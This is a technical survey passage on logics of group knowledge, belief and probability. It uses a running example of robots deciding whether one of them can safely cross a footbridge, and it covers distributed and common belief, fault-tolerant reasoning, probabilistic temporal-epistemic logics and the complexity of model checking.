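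Distributed knowledge is usually harder to obtain than in the footbridge example. There, the intersection of b's and c's rows at every world contains only that world, so b and c have distributed knowledge of every true proposition. Van der Hoek and colleagues note the same result for interpreted systems, a common way of modelling distributed computing, and consider it perhaps too optimistic. Suppose that the bridge could fail at loose-strong only if a hidden cable were also corroded, and that the cable is corroded. Then ◇fail would still be true and a's belief would still be false, but b and c could not rule out a sound cable, so they would not have distributed knowledge of ◇fail. Agent a can therefore be wrong even when B_a(□safe) ∧ D_G(◇fail) is false.

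### Comparing what different groups know

The formula with D_G requires the group to have information that agent a lacks. *Comparing Knowledge* (Baltag and Smets, 2025) develops a logic for such comparisons. In this logic, A ⪯ B means "group A knows at least as much as group B", and it is true at a world when the intersection of the rows in A lies inside the intersection of the rows in B. The better-informed group is on the left because it has fewer worlds left to consider. If A ⪯ B, then everything that is distributed knowledge in B is also distributed knowledge in A. Two groups are incomparable if neither knows at least as much as the other.

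On the footbridge, {b, c} knows strictly more than a at every world, while b and c are incomparable. Baltag and Smets would call agent a an "epistemic free-rider" in the group {a, b, c}, because it adds nothing to what b and c know together.

In S5, a group that knows at least as much as another always has distributed knowledge of this fact. The less informed group may not know that the other is better informed. For example, someone whose data a hacker has copied may not realise that the hacker now knows everything they know. But a group that does not know at least as much as another does know that it doesn't.

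Two groups can also be incomparable without either knowing it. Suppose someone announces to all the robots that the world is not firm-calm. At loose-strong, b still cannot rule out loose-calm and c still cannot rule out firm-strong, so they remain incomparable. But b cannot rule out that c knows more, because if the wind were calm, c could now infer that the world was loose-calm. Likewise, c cannot rule out that b knows more. Baltag and Smets use an equivalent example with two coins in a box.

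These results apply to B_a(□safe) ∧ D_G(◇fail). If a knew at least as much as G, it would know ◇fail, but it cannot know this while believing □safe. So a does not know at least as much as G, and in S5 it knows that it does not. If a belongs to G, it also knows that G knows at least as much as it does, because every group knows at least as much as each of its members. Such an agent knows that the group is better informed and is still certain that every future is safe. This is possible because a believes that the group's additional information does not include ◇fail.

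An agent like this cannot mistakenly believe that it knows as much as the group, though real agents make that mistake. The guarantee depends on axiom 5. Baltag and Smets give a model without it in which one agent knows more than another but considers it possible that the other knows more. They leave to future work both false beliefs about which group is better informed and comparisons restricted to a topic. Restricting the comparison to a topic would matter even for the robots. If robot a had a private reading of its battery level, it would become incomparable with {b, c}, although it would know no more about the bridge than before.

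## Combining beliefs when a member is wrong

When a group pools its members' knowledge, the result is always consistent, because every member's knowledge row contains the actual world. A belief row may leave that world out. If we nevertheless combine beliefs in the same way, a group has distributed belief in φ when φ is true at every world in the intersection of its members' belief rows. Suppose that b and c believe exactly what they know, so that only a has a false belief. At loose-strong, the intersections are:

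| Group | Worlds compatible with all members' beliefs | What the group believes about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | firm-strong | □safe |
| {b, c} | loose-strong | ◇fail |
| {a, b} | none | everything |
| {a, b, c} | none | everything |

Robot a believes the deck is firm and b believes it is loose, so no world fits both beliefs. Every proposition is vacuously true across an empty set of worlds. The group {a, b, c} therefore has distributed belief in □safe, ◇fail and any contradiction, although each robot's own beliefs are consistent. Adding robots would not help, because a larger group keeps every distributed belief of its subgroups.

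Robot a could follow either of two rules. The strict rule lets it cross only if the group believes □safe. The lenient rule lets it cross unless the group believes ◇fail. At loose-strong the group believes both □safe and ◇fail, so the strict rule allows a to cross and the lenient rule forbids it.

### Looking for consistent subgroups

Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2024), in *Variations on distributed belief*, avoid the contradiction by pooling beliefs only within subgroups that do not contradict themselves. They call a subgroup maximally consistent if some world is compatible with all its members' beliefs, and adding any other member of the group would leave no such world. At loose-strong, the maximally consistent subgroups of {a, b, c} are {a, c} and {b, c}. This leads to two kinds of group belief:

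- A group has cautious distributed belief in φ if every maximally consistent subgroup has distributed belief in φ.
- A group has bold distributed belief in φ if at least one maximally consistent subgroup has distributed belief in φ.

For cautious belief, we take the union of the subgroups' rows, which here contains firm-strong and loose-strong. The group cautiously believes that the wind is strong, because it is strong at both worlds. It has no cautious belief about whether the bridge can fail, because the deck is firm at one world and loose at the other. The strict rule now forbids agent a from crossing, but the lenient rule allows it.

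A group's cautious beliefs are contradictory only if every member's own beliefs are. But a group can lose a belief by gaining a member. Robots b and c cautiously believe ◇fail as a pair, but not once a joins them. Introspection can also fail. At firm-strong, all three robots' beliefs are compatible, and the group cautiously believes that the deck is firm. At loose-strong, the group lacks this belief but does not cautiously believe that it lacks it, because firm-strong is in the group's row there. Axiom 5 therefore fails for the group, although it holds for each robot. Lindqvist and colleagues prove that axiom 4 can fail in the same way.

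Cautious belief also gives every consistent member a veto. Robot a belongs to at least one maximally consistent subgroup of any group that includes it. That subgroup's row lies inside a's belief row, where □safe is always true, so no group that includes a can cautiously believe ◇fail, however many of its other members believe it. If we replace the K_G in B_a(□safe) ∧ K_G(◇fail) with cautious belief, the formula is contradictory whenever a belongs to G, as it was for E_G.

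With bold belief, the formula is true in the footbridge example. The subgroup {b, c} supports ◇fail, so {a, b, c} boldly believes it. But {a, c} supports □safe, so the group boldly believes that as well. The group never boldly believes a contradiction such as "□safe and ◇fail", because no consistent subgroup supports one. As a result, we can no longer combine two of the group's beliefs and draw conclusions from them. As with ordinary distributed belief, the strict crossing rule allows a to cross and the lenient rule forbids it. A designer would therefore need the lenient rule with bold belief and the strict rule with cautious belief.

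Both definitions include or exclude all of a robot's beliefs together. Suppose only robot a has seen that a gate on the far bank is open. Nobody disputes this, but {b, c} has no belief about the gate, so {a, b, c} does not cautiously believe that it is open. The group loses a's correct information about the gate because a is wrong about the deck.

### Weighing beliefs by strength

Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) combine individual statements instead of whole agents. Each agent has a belief base, which is a list of statements, each with a numerical strength. The group's strength for a statement is the sum of the members' strengths for it. A world's implausibility for the group is the total strength of the statements that are false there. The group believes φ to degree k if φ is true at every world whose implausibility is at most k. In other words, the group could still infer φ after giving up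 any information with a total strength of k or less.

Suppose that a believes "the deck is firm" with strength 1, b believes "the deck is loose" with strength 3, and c believes "the wind is strong" with strength 2:

| World | Statements that are false there | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| loose-strong | firm | 1 |
| loose-calm | firm, strong | 3 |
| firm-strong | loose | 3 |
| firm-calm | loose, strong | 5 |

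No world has an implausibility of 0, so the group believes everything to degree 0. At degrees 1 and 2, only loose-strong counts, and the group believes ◇fail. At degree 3, firm-strong and loose-calm also count, and the group no longer believes ◇fail. Lorini and Rozplokhas measure the disagreement in a group by how much strength its beliefs must lose to become consistent, which is 1 here. If the crossing rules ignore beliefs with a degree below 1, both forbid a from crossing. The group would also keep a's belief about the gate, at least to degree 1 if a holds it with strength 1.

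Disagreements about separate matters add up. In an example from the same paper, a committee of four decides whether to fund a project. Ann believes the idea is innovative and Cath believes it is not, while Bob believes the applicants are of a high scientific standard and John believes they are not. The group's disagreement is at least the strength of the weaker belief about the idea plus the strength of the weaker belief about the applicants.

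The outcome depends on the strengths of the beliefs. If a and b were equally confident, the group would believe only that the wind is strong, as with cautious belief. If we swapped their strengths, the group would believe □safe, and both rules would allow a to cross. By adding the strengths, we also assume that the agents are independent and deserve equal weight. Suppose that a's belief comes from an old inspection record, and that three more robots have loaded the same record and believe it with strength 1 each. "The deck is firm" would then have a total strength of 4, against 3 for "the deck is loose". The group would believe □safe because it had counted one outdated record four times.

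### Pooling evidence instead of conclusions

Baltag and colleagues extend fallible knowledge and evidence-based belief from single agents to groups. They pool all the members' hard and soft evidence and apply the individual definitions to the pool, so evidence can support a group belief only if nothing else in the pool contradicts it. They call the result virtual group knowledge and belief, because it matches what each member would know and believe if the members shared all their evidence.

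In the footbridge example, the result depends on how reliable b's camera is. If its image is hard evidence, the pooled information rules out the firm worlds, and a's inspection record no longer counts. With c's wind reading, the group {a, b, c} then knows ◇fail, so the formula with virtual group knowledge can be true even if a belongs to G.

Suppose instead that the camera and the wind sensor can both fail, so that all the evidence is soft. The image contradicts the record, so neither can support a group belief about the deck. The wind reading is compatible with both, so the group believes, and knows, only that the wind is strong. Before the robots pooled their evidence, b fallibly knew that the deck was loose, because b's image was true and b had no evidence against it, but this knowledge is lost after pooling.

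A group can even lose knowledge that all its members have when they share their evidence. Baltag and colleagues imagine a murder trial in which either being caught in the act or intending to kill would establish Charles's guilt. Alice, the jury foreperson, has true testimony that he intended to kill, but also a friend's false alibi for him. Detective Bob has a true statement from a drunk witness who saw the killing, but also forged love letters suggesting that Charles had no such intent. Each knows that Charles is guilty, because each has one true piece of evidence that is enough to establish it. When they share everything, the alibi counts against Bob's witness and the letters count against Alice's testimony. Together, the false evidence forms a consistent story in which Charles is innocent, and neither Alice nor Bob still believes that he is guilty.

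Some logicians regard this as a defect and have proposed definitions under which a group always keeps its members' knowledge. In the footbridge example, the group would then keep b's knowledge that the deck is loose. Baltag and colleagues reply that the members could achieve this only by sharing what they know and nothing else, which agents with fallible knowledge cannot do.

What remains is a weaker principle, which they call weak monotonicity:

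(K_i φ ∧ B_G φ) → K_G φ.

Knowledge here is fallible, and belief is based on evidence. A group knows φ when it believes φ and has true evidence for it. A member that knows φ contributes the true evidence, so the group knows φ if it also believes φ. For example, robot c knows that the wind is strong and the group believes it, so the group knows it. Robot b knows that the deck is loose, but the group does not believe this, so the group does not know it.

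Another of their axioms limits the damage by ensuring that a group never believes anything that contradicts its members' combined knowledge. Robot b fallibly knows that the deck is loose, robot c fallibly knows that the wind is strong, and together these imply ◇fail. Robot a's record can therefore stop the group from believing ◇fail, but it cannot make the group believe □safe. The strict rule forbids robot a from crossing in either version of the example, while the lenient rule allows it when all the evidence is soft. Unlike the graded method, this method does not count repeated evidence. This keeps three more copies of the inspection record from swaying the group, but it also means that ten independent cameras showing a loose deck could not outweigh one record.

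### Memory and common belief

Soft evidence is often something an agent saw earlier. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) models agents that know only what they can see now. An agent believes that anything else is still as it last saw it, unless it has seen evidence of a change. If robot a saw a firm deck yesterday and the deck has come loose since, the robot has a justified false belief.

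Hu and colleagues extend these "justified perspectives" to groups. Earlier methods typically settled conflicts by ranking agents or propositions, whereas theirs removes the conflicting beliefs. This always keeps the group's distributed belief consistent, but the group may not believe something that one of its subgroups believes. On the footbridge, removing both beliefs about the deck would leave only the belief that the wind is strong, so agent a could cross under the lenient rule but not under the strict one.

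They also define common belief, which works like common knowledge with "believes" in place of "knows". In their example, two agents take turns looking at a number in a box, and each sees when the other looks. The first agent sees a 2. Someone then secretly subtracts 1, and the second agent sees a 1. Each assumes that the other saw the same number, so each is wrong about what the other believes. The two agents still commonly believe that the number is less than 3, although neither ever knew that the other knew this.

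Common belief can also be false. If a, b and c had all inspected the deck yesterday in full view of one another, and none had looked since, they could commonly believe □safe at loose-strong. Both rules would then allow a to cross. None of the methods for resolving conflicts would help, because the robots' beliefs would not conflict.

If a belongs to G, the group cannot commonly believe ◇fail while a believes □safe, because common belief requires each member to believe ◇fail. But a can be wrong about what the group commonly believes. In the original footbridge example, a and b commonly believe at both firm worlds that the deck is firm. These are the only worlds in a's belief row, so at loose-strong a believes that it shares this common belief with b. It is wrong, because b does not believe there that the deck is firm. If a and b had agreed to step onto the bridge together when they commonly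 believed □safe, a would set off expecting b to come too, but b would stay where it was.

*Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief* (Bonanno and Nehring, 2000) uses an example with this structure to show that common belief need not satisfy KD45 even when every member's belief does. At loose-strong, a and b do not commonly believe that the deck is firm, but they also do not commonly believe that they lack this common belief, because a thinks they have it. Axiom 5 therefore fails. Bonanno and Nehring prove that it is common knowledge that axiom 5 holds for common belief exactly when it is common knowledge that the members are "cautious". A cautious agent believes that something is common belief only if the agent knows that it is.

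Checking infinitely many levels of belief also requires a lot of computation. *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective* (Lorini and Rapion, 2022) proposes an explicit form of common belief, in which each agent stores both φ and the statement that the group explicitly and commonly believes φ. Explicit common belief implies ordinary common belief, but not the reverse. It also makes it easier to decide whether a formula can be true. With ordinary common belief, this problem is EXPTIME-hard, so the time required can grow exponentially with the formula's length. With explicit common belief, it is in PSPACE, so the memory required grows only polynomially.

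### Messages from members that may be faulty

The methods so far start from what the members believe or have seen. A robot on a network has only the messages it receives, and a faulty robot may send anything. If agent i is correct and sends the message φ, the receiver can conclude that i believes φ, in Kuznets's sense of belief relative to the assumption "I am working correctly". If i is faulty, the message conveys nothing. His "hope" operator H_i covers both cases:

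H_i φ := correct_i → K_i(correct_i → φ).

Despite its name, the hope operator H_i describes what a receiver learns from a message. If i is correct and H_i φ is true, then φ is true. If i is faulty, H_i φ is true for every φ, including contradictions. The group {a, b, c} likewise had distributed belief in everything, but here the contradiction is confined to one agent. Correctness also needs no separate symbol, because agent i is correct exactly when H_i does not hold of a contradiction.

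Let us count a as faulty because its assumption about the deck is false. It reports a firm deck, b reports a loose deck and c reports a strong wind. If we assume that at most one robot is faulty, we can reason as follows:

1. The reports of a and b contradict each other, so at least one of these two robots is faulty.
2. At most one robot is faulty, so c is correct.
3. The wind is strong, because c is correct and reported it.

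These reports are not enough to determine whether a or b is faulty. Suppose a fourth robot, d, also reports a loose deck. If a were correct, b and d would both be faulty, which would exceed the limit. So a is faulty and the other three are correct, which means the deck is loose, the wind is strong and ◇fail is true. Both crossing rules now forbid a from crossing.

In general, if at most f agents are faulty, any message sent by f + 1 different agents must be true, because at least one of them is correct. Kuznets derives this principle in a logic with knowledge and hope operators for each agent. Unlike the other methods' conclusions, ◇fail is certain to be true here if the limit on faulty agents holds. If b and d were both faulty, the same argument would lead to the false conclusion that a was faulty.

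Hope also does not account for any knowledge of the kind of fault. Kuznets therefore describes a more general operator called creed, which makes the meaning of a message depend on the type of agent that sent it. In puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, a knave's statement that φ is true means that φ is false. If the other robots knew that robot a only repeats its inspection record, they could likewise treat its message as information about the record, not the deck.

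Systems that rely on a limit f usually leave the faulty agents as they are and make sure the correct ones can outvote them. Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems*, warn that such systems can typically guarantee nothing once more than f agents are faulty. Their logic describes systems that instead find and repair faulty agents. For each agent, a formula specifies the worlds at which that agent is correct after the repair. For example, the formula for robot a could be "a was already correct, or b has diagnosed a fault in a". A repaired agent may still have false information in its memory, so the logic has a separate operation for changing that information. After a reset, robot a could pass every self-test and still believe that the deck was firm, until something replaced the old inspection record.

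## Probability over futures

The operators □ and ◇ do not express how likely a fall is. To compare how much risk the robots' readings reveal, we need each robot's probability that a will fall, based on what that robot can observe.

### Runs, points and a prior

In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Probability*, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern (1994) gave every agent a probability space at every world, in addition to its accessibility relation. A probability space consists of a set of possibilities, a collection of the subsets that have a probability, and a measure that assigns the probabilities. Formulas can then state that an agent's probability for φ is at least 0.9, and that an agent knows or does not know this. Martiny and Möller (2016) note in *PDT Logic* that this general framework does not guarantee that the set of worlds where φ is true has a probability.

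Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, avoid this problem by deriving all the spaces from a single prior. A run is one complete history of the system, which gives the state of the environment and of every agent at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point (r, m) is run r at time m, and an agent cannot tell two points apart if it has the same information at both. The prior μ assigns probabilities to sets of runs. If every agent knows what time it is, then agent i's probability for φ at the point (r, m) is

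Pr_i(φ) = μ(runs that i cannot rule out and where φ is true at time m) ÷ μ(runs that i cannot rule out).

Agent i discards the runs that its information rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. All agents share μ, so their probabilities differ only because they have observed different things.

The prior comes from a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random with probabilities that depend only on its current state. To find the probability of a finite stretch of history, we multiply the probability of its first state by the probability of each later step.

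For the footbridge, suppose that the deck is loose with probability 0.1 and that the wind is strong with probability 0.1, independently of the deck. There are then five runs:

| Run | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| loose-strong, a falls | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004 |
| loose-strong, a gets across | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006 |
| loose-calm, a gets across | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| firm-strong, a gets across | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
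| firm-calm, a gets across | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

At loose-strong, before a steps onto the deck, the robots' information gives these credences:

| Information | Worlds it leaves open | Credence that a will fall | Credence in ◇fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| a's | all four | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| b's | loose-strong, loose-calm | 0.004 ÷ 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.1 |
| c's | loose-strong, firm-strong | 0.004 ÷ 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.1 |
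| b's and c's pooled | loose-strong | 0.004 ÷ 0.01 = 0.4 | 1 |

The table gives robot a's credences without its assumption that the deck is firm. With that assumption, its credence in a fall would be 0.

The pooled credence is ten times as high as b's or c's. Robot b's reading and c's each make a fall ten times as likely as it was under the prior. Because the deck and the wind are independent, the two readings together make it a hundred times as likely. Averaging b's and c's credences would give 0.04, which leaves out this combined effect.

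The last two columns differ because ◇fail depends only on the present state of the bridge, while a fall also depends on chance.

An agent that knows φ always gives it probability 1. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that the converse holds for formulas whose truth depends only on the run so far, which include □safe and ◇fail. The converse can fail for predictions about an endless future. If agent a crosses every day in loose-strong conditions until it falls, the probability of n safe crossings in a row is 0.6ⁿ. This approaches 0 as n grows, so a will eventually fall with probability 1. But nobody can know that it will, because the run on which it crosses safely forever is still possible.

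### Which probability is "the" probability?

Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, Probability, and Adversaries*, showed that conditioning on an agent's own information is only one of several reasonable choices. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin and looks at it, while another agent knows the coin was tossed but never sees the result. One can argue that the second agent's probability for heads is still 1/2, since it has learned nothing about the result, or that the coin has already landed, so the probability is now either 0 or 1 and the agent doesn't know which.

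The two answers use different probability spaces. The answer 1/2 comes from all the points the agent cannot rule out, while "0 or 1" comes from only those that share the whole present state, including how the coin landed. On the footbridge, a fall has probability 0.004 given a's own information. Given the whole present state, it has probability 0.4 at loose-strong and 0 at the other three worlds, and a knows only that the probability is either 0.4 or 0. The average of these values, weighted by the prior, is 0.004.

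Halpern and Tuttle explain the difference with a betting game. An opponent offers an agent a bet that costs one dollar and returns a stated payoff if some event happens. Suppose b, which sees a loose deck, is offered $1.05 if a crosses safely. By b's own information, a safe crossing has a probability of 0.96, so the bet returns 0.96 × 1.05 = $1.008 on average. Robot b should accept this offer from a, which knows nothing that b does not. But c could make the offer only in strong wind, when a safe crossing has a probability of 0.6 and b would get back only $0.63 on average. To be sure of breaking even on average against c, b would need a payoff of at least 1 ÷ 0.6, or about $1.67.

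Halpern and Tuttle prove that the right space for a bet contains the points that neither the agent nor its opponent can rule out. If the opponent has no extra information, this is the agent's own space. If the opponent knows the whole present state, it is the space that gives "0 or 1" for the coin. On the footbridge, the wind does not depend on what anyone knows, so 0.004 is the appropriate probability of a fall given what a's sensors show. If an attacker with a wind sensor decided when a should cross, it could send a across only in strong winds, which would raise the probability to 0.04.

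Halpern and Tuttle treat three influences on a bet as adversaries, and the opponent's information is one of them. Another adversary makes the choices that have no probabilities. If we had no idea how often the wind is strong, we would have no single prior over the runs, but one probability space for strong winds, where a's credence in a fall is 0.04, and another for calm weather, where it is 0. Robot a could then know only that the probability is at most 0.04.

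The remaining adversary chooses when to place the bet, which matters if an agent has no clock. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and this agent bets that the latest toss landed heads. Unless all ten tosses land heads, the adversary can wait to place the bet until the latest toss is tails. The agent can therefore be sure only that its probability of winning is at least 1/1024.

*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) presents a logic that has knowledge operators for the agents but assigns probabilities from an adversary's viewpoint. Its operator P_{≤s} φ means that the adversary gives φ a probability of at most s.

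### Logics of probability, time and agents

Several logics combine these probabilities with temporal operators. *A logic of Probabilistic Knowledge and Strategy* (Huang and Luo, 2013) introduced PATEL*, which also describes what groups of agents can bring about. PATEL is a restricted version of PATEL*. *Strategies, Credences, and Shannon Entropy* (Jamroga, Godziszewski and Murano, 2025) proposed a more general version, PATLC, or "PATL with Credences". Martiny and Möller's PDT logic uses probability ranges and explicit times. COGWED, from *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic* (Chen, Primiero and colleagues, 2015), calculates degrees of belief from the structure of the model. PRTL*, from *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019), includes an agent's expectations about other agents' goals and intentions.

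The table gives a formula in each logic for the moment before agent a steps onto the deck. F fail means a failure occurs at some time on the run, and EF fail is another way to write ◇fail.

| Logic | What the degree measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| PATEL* | probability of a future, given the agent's current observation | Pr_a^{≤0.004}(F fail) |
| PATLC | probability that the present state has some property | K_a^{≤0.01} ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩^{≥0.4}(F fail) |
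| PDT logic | range of probabilities for an event at a stated time | B_{a,1}^{0.002, 0.008}(fail_2) |
| COGWED | proportion of the indistinguishable states, by number or by weight | EF fail ∧ B^a_{<0.05}(EF fail) |
| PRTL* | probability of a future, including guesses about other agents | B_a^{≥0.9}(F braced) |

In PATEL*, the formula means that agent a assigns a probability of at most 0.004 to a fall. Such a bound must hold whatever the agents do. If agent a could also stay where it was, "at most 0.004" would still be true, but "at least 0.004" would be false.

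The logic has a group probability only inside the strategy operator. If a has no choice but to cross, ⟨⟨{b, c}⟩⟩^{≥0.4}(F fail) expresses the pooled credence. Huang and Luo calculate it by multiplying the members' probabilities for each state that no member can rule out, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. For b and c, the only such state is loose-strong, which gives the correct credence of 0.4.

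For a and b, however, the rule gives the wrong answer. Robot a has no readings, so the pair should have b's credence of 0.04. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for loose-strong and 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 for loose-calm. After rescaling, loose-strong has a probability of about 0.012, and the credence in a fall drops to about 0.005. Both robots' probabilities already include the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice. The rule would be appropriate if each member's probabilities reflected only its own separate evidence.

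PATLC separates uncertainty about the present from chance in the future. Its formula in the table means that agent a has a credence of at most 0.01 that the chance of a fall is 0.4 or more. The inner operator has an empty group because no agent needs to act to produce this chance. A credence of 0.004 in a fall could also come from a bridge that always had a 0.004 chance of failing, and this formula would distinguish the two cases.

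PATLC also allows an agent's credences to differ between states that the agent cannot tell apart. In an example from Jamroga and colleagues, a coercer learns, with 70% confidence, how someone voted. The coercer's credence that the vote was for candidate A is 0.7 if it was for A and 0.3 if it was against. The coercer cannot tell these two states apart, so it does not know its own credence. This conflicts with the principle that agents know what they believe. In PATEL*, an agent's probabilities depend only on its observation, so they are the same at all the states it cannot tell apart.

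The same paper introduces another logic, PATLH, which measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy. Entropy is 0 when an agent is certain and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. Robot a's credence in ◇fail is 0.01, which gives an entropy of about 0.08 bits. A credence of 0.99 would give the same entropy, so entropy can show that a is nearly certain, but not that it is nearly certain of the wrong answer. Jamroga and colleagues prove that PATLC can express everything PATLH can, but not the reverse.

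PDT logic is useful when the prior is uncertain. Suppose we know only that the probability of strong wind is between 0.05 and 0.2. Robot a's credence in a fall is then between 0.002 and 0.008, and robot b's is between 0.02 and 0.08. The table gives the formula for a's credence at time 1 in a possible fall at time 2. The pooled credence is still exactly 0.4, because once c has sensed strong wind, the prior probability of strong wind no longer matters. Martiny and Möller also use finite time frames, in which knowledge and probability 1 coincide.

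### Two ways to measure degrees of belief in COGWED

In COGWED's simpler semantics, a group's degree of belief in φ is the proportion of states in its distributed-knowledge row where φ is true. On the footbridge, the degrees of belief in ◇fail are 1/4 for a, 1/2 for b and for c, and 1 for b and c together. Counting states requires no prior, but it treats a loose deck as being as likely as a firm one. The result also depends on how the modeller divides the states. Splitting each firm world in two by deck colour would lower a's degree of belief to 1/6, even though colour does not affect safety.

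Chen and colleagues used the counting semantics to study Air France flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. A sensor failure had produced incorrect speed readings, and the pilots did not recognise that the plane was stalling. The model had about 160,000 reachable states, and the team checked the formula

EF(stall ∧ B^pilot_{<0.05}(stall)).

The plane can therefore be stalling while the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is below 5%. There were 25 such states, and in five of them that belief was below 1.5%. In those five, the speed sensor was faulty and the stall warning was silent because it switches off at very low speeds. The exact percentages depend on how finely the model divides quantities such as speed and altitude. But in the model, when the warning is silent, the pilot can't rule out many states in which the plane is not stalling, and Chen and colleagues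 suggest an additional visual indicator to rule out some of them.

COGWED's other semantics weights states by how likely the system is to reach them. Before agent a steps onto the bridge, these weights are proportional to the prior, so a's degree of belief in ◇fail is 0.01 and b's is 0.1. The COGWED formula in the table is therefore true at loose-strong under this semantics, but false if we count states instead.

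This semantics also covers agents that do not know the time. Suppose that a firm deck comes loose with probability 0.1 each day, and that a does not know how long ago the last inspection took place. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later days receive, and a's degree of belief that the deck is loose is

0.1β ÷ (1 − 0.9β).

This is about 0.09 for β = 0.5, 0.47 for β = 0.9 and 0.91 for β = 0.99. Halpern and Tuttle would let an adversary choose the day, which gives a guarantee, while COGWED gives a single number that depends heavily on the modeller's choice of β.

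### Beliefs about what others will do

In PRTL*, an agent has a probability distribution over how other agents' goals and intentions may change, and these distributions can differ between agents. Suppose robot b can brace the deck, which would make a fall impossible, and robot a expects b to do so with probability 0.9. Robot a's credence in a fall is then 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0004. If b does not intend to brace the deck, a is too confident because it has misjudged b. Another robot with the same readings could have a different credence, even if both started from the same distribution over the system's initial states.

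Huang and colleagues developed the logic PRTL* to study when people and robots should trust each other. It can express, for example, that one agent will eventually trust another to complete a task with at least a given probability.

### Checking formulas automatically

Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a formula is true in a given model. The footbridge has only five runs, so we can check formulas by hand. Checking becomes much harder when the system can run forever and the agents remember what they have observed.

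Even without probabilities, checking what agents know can take a great deal of computation if they remember their past observations. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, compares linear temporal logic with and without knowledge operators. Without them, model checking needs memory that grows polynomially. With them, for agents that remember all their observations, the problem is still decidable but in general non-elementary, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the computation needed. The problem is easier if formulas do not alternate between different agents' knowledge. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, prove that it is then EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory.

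Adding probability makes the problem undecidable. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that, for agents with perfect recall, no algorithm can decide in every finite Markov chain whether

EF(Pr_i(p) > c)

is true, where p is a basic proposition. This formula means that agent i's credence in p can at some time exceed c.

Their proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of letters, change state at random after each letter, and accept the string with some probability. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts some string with a probability above a given threshold. Van der Meyden and Patra turn the automaton into a Markov chain that produces letters at random. The agent sees each letter but not the automaton's state. After any string of letters, the agent's credence that the automaton is in an accepting state equals the probability that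 the automaton accepts that string. An algorithm that could decide whether the credence ever exceeds c could therefore solve the automaton problem.

For example, a robot might inspect the footbridge every day and remember all its readings. No general method can determine whether some series of readings would raise its credence that the deck is loose above 0.9. We could still answer the question for the next 30 days by checking every possible series, and for some bridges we could answer it for all time.

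The problem is easier when agents forget past observations, but some difficulties remain. Van der Meyden and Patra show that, for an agent that knows only the time and its current observation, an algorithm for deciding whether its credence in p must at some time equal c would also solve Skolem's problem. That problem asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero, and in 2015 they described it as unsolved since the 1930s. Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko had earlier found an algorithm for a related logic, but it excludes a set of thresholds that can be made arbitrarily small but not empty.

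If formulas can also combine probabilities at different times into polynomials, the problem is undecidable, even for one particular chain with four states. Van der Meyden and Patra choose the chain so that, for any polynomial equation with integer coefficients, a formula can state that the equation has a solution in the natural numbers. Deciding whether such equations have solutions is Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve.

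A threshold of 0 avoids these problems. Whether an event ever has a probability above 0 depends only on which states the chain can reach, so an algorithm can ignore the exact probabilities and search a graph. In a finite chain, ◇fail is true exactly when a failure has a positive probability from the present state, so the same search can check it. It is harder to check whether a's credence in a failure will ever exceed 0.05.

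Other restrictions also make model checking feasible:

| Logic | Restriction | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|---|
| PATEL* | agents have no memory | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| PATEL | also, every temporal operator directly follows a strategy operator | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |
| PCTLK_n, a part of PATEL | also, strategy operators apply only to all the agents together | polynomial time |
| PATLC | the group uses memoryless, non-random strategies | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
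| COGWED | finite set of states, either semantics | polynomial time |

A 2-EXPTIME-complete problem can take time doubly exponential in the size of the input. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time if it could get immediate answers to problems in NP, such as whether a propositional formula can be true. Δ₃ᴾ is defined the same way, but with immediate answers to harder problems than those in NP. Most of the extra computation in PATEL and PATLC comes from searching for strategies. For a formula about credences alone, Jamroga and colleagues' algorithm adds up the probabilities of the relevant states in polynomial time.

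Polynomial algorithms can still be slow. Chen and colleagues used COGWED's weighted semantics to calculate a degree of belief, which took about ten seconds for a chain with 1,000 states and about 26 minutes for one with 10,000.

Model checking for PRTL* is undecidable in general because agents' beliefs depend on an ever-growing history. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) also considers a simpler logic with operators for goals and intentions but none for belief. If the agents' attitudes never change, model checking this simpler logic takes at most polynomial memory. It takes polynomial time if every temporal operator is also paired with its own probability or path operator.

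*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) studies a language that can express the probability that an agent knows something, such as the 0.1 probability that b knows the deck is loose. Deciding whether a formula in this language is true in every model is PSPACE-complete when the models are limited to those in which each state has finitely many successors. The paper also identifies several fragments of the language for which this takes only polynomial time.

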